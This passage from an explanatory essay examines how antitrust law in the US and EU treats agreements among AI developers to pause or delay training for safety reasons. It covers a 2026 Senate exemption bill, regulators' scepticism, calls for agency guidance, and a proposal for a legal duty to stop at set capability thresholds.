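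An agreement that doesn't qualify can still be legal if it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions and leaves some competition. European law may be more favorable to safety agreements than American law on this point. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, benefits to society can count in favor of a sustainability agreement if the people who benefit largely overlap with the customers it disadvantages. Developers could make a similar argument for a pause, because a catastrophe would harm AI customers along with everyone else. They would still have to prove that the danger was real and that a less restrictive agreement wouldn't be enough.

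### The exemption bill

Some members of Congress want to settle the question in the United States with a new exemption. On 23 July 2026, two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), that would let companies exchange information about AI security risks and agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI. The risks they could cite for such an agreement include weapons, attacks on infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists Google and the advocacy group Encode AI among the bill's supporters.

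The bill sets these conditions for an agreed delay:

- The companies must give the Justice Department written notice before the delay starts, stating the risk and the scope of the restriction.
- Reducing the risk must be their exclusive purpose, apart from an insubstantial part.
- If somebody sues them, they have to prove their purpose and their good faith.
- A court can still stop the agreement if the attorney general shows that it would probably increase the risks overall.

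The exclusive-purpose test could be hard to pass. Research cartels often raise their members' profits by cutting research, so a developer that expected to save money would have to persuade a court that the savings had hardly influenced its decision.

In other ways, the bill is generous to the companies. They have to notify the Justice Department but don't need its approval, and the delay needs no end date. The department must keep the notice secret, so customers might not know that a pause existed. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, was stricter. It would have required the companies to notify the FTC as well. Either agency could have removed their protection by determining that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition.

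Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense policy bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that they had secured a narrow one earlier in the year. Congress was still working on the bill in November, when industry groups wanted to use it to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the model for the AI exemption. A stopgap keeps the 2015 law's protections in place only until 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. A company that relied on a similar AI law would therefore have to consider what would happen to a pause if the law expired during it.

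The Trump administration has been hostile to AI companies' requests for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. (In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out.) Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports the personal opinion of Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman. He said that companies asking for new regulations were asking for "barriers to entry", and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when they also wanted an antitrust exemption.

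### Exemption, guidance or neither

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) supports a narrow exemption because legal uncertainty can prevent even a pause that a court would eventually allow. A developer's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, treble damages and state attorneys general who needn't follow federal policy. Felstead proposes amending the 1984 law to cover limits on output that have a demonstrable link to reducing risk. The limits would apply only in response to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and the process would be transparent, time-limited and open to review. The July bill falls well short of this proposal because it has no time limit and keeps notices secret.

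Just Security gives an example of a modest agreement that an exemption could make possible. A recent executive order asks developers to let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Several companies might be willing to allow more time, but each would fear losing customers if it did so alone. An agreement to wait together would solve that problem but might violate competition law.

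Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose an exemption and call the companies' request for one "a ruse". Economics gives some support to that suspicion, because a research cartel can be profitable even if nobody is in danger, and its members could describe the result as caution. An exemption would make it harder for customers to expose a false safety claim, especially if the agreement was secret.

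Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of the joint safety work they want to do. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for this work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The argument is persuasive for shared tests and incident reports, but much less persuasive for a pause.

Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted the authorities to explain what companies may do. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law, which is an advantage when the technology changes every few months. That contributor also warned against letting agencies excuse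 harm to competition for the sake of safety, since advocates of other political goals could then claim the same treatment.

Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells them how the department views a specific plan. A developer with a written plan for a joint testing center could reasonably start there, but Just Security notes that these reviews often take months.

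There has been no general guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the 2000 guidelines. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against withdrawing them, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption. By June 2026, the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines. The research institute RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others asked them to address cooperation on AI risks. The agencies had issued no guidance on such cooperation by early August, and the Chamber's contributors were still asking for it in mid-November.

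New guidelines would help most with sharing safety research. The old guidelines presumed that a collaboration was legal if its members held at most 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with a joint research project. A pause among all the leading developers would fail both tests. Guidelines also don't bind private plaintiffs, so they wouldn't have stopped the *Buist* lawsuit.

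### A legal duty to stop

Congress could avoid most of these problems by requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capability thresholds. Developers would then be obeying the law rather than keeping a promise to rivals, so there would be no agreement to challenge. Felstead writes that complying with a binding legal mandate "is plainly not a conspiracy among competitors".

A legal duty would also make a limit easier to enforce. It would cover developers that would never join an agreement, and the government could punish a breach without relying on rivals to carry out their threats. Companies wouldn't have to prove that safety was their only purpose. Congress would already have decided whether safety outweighs competition, so courts wouldn't have to.

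Official encouragement doesn't exempt an agreement from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't defend price-fixing by showing that government officials had known about it and tacitly approved. Developers that agreed at a White House meeting to limit the speed of their research would face the same difficulty. The White House Accord doesn't limit capability research, so it couldn't justify such a limit in any case.

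A law would solve most of the problem, but not all of it. An American statute wouldn't bind a developer in China, and somebody would still have to choose the thresholds and revise them as methods improved. The developers could also break competition law by agreeing on matters that the statute left open. The European Commission punished the German carmakers, for example, for agreeing not to do better than the legal limit on emissions.
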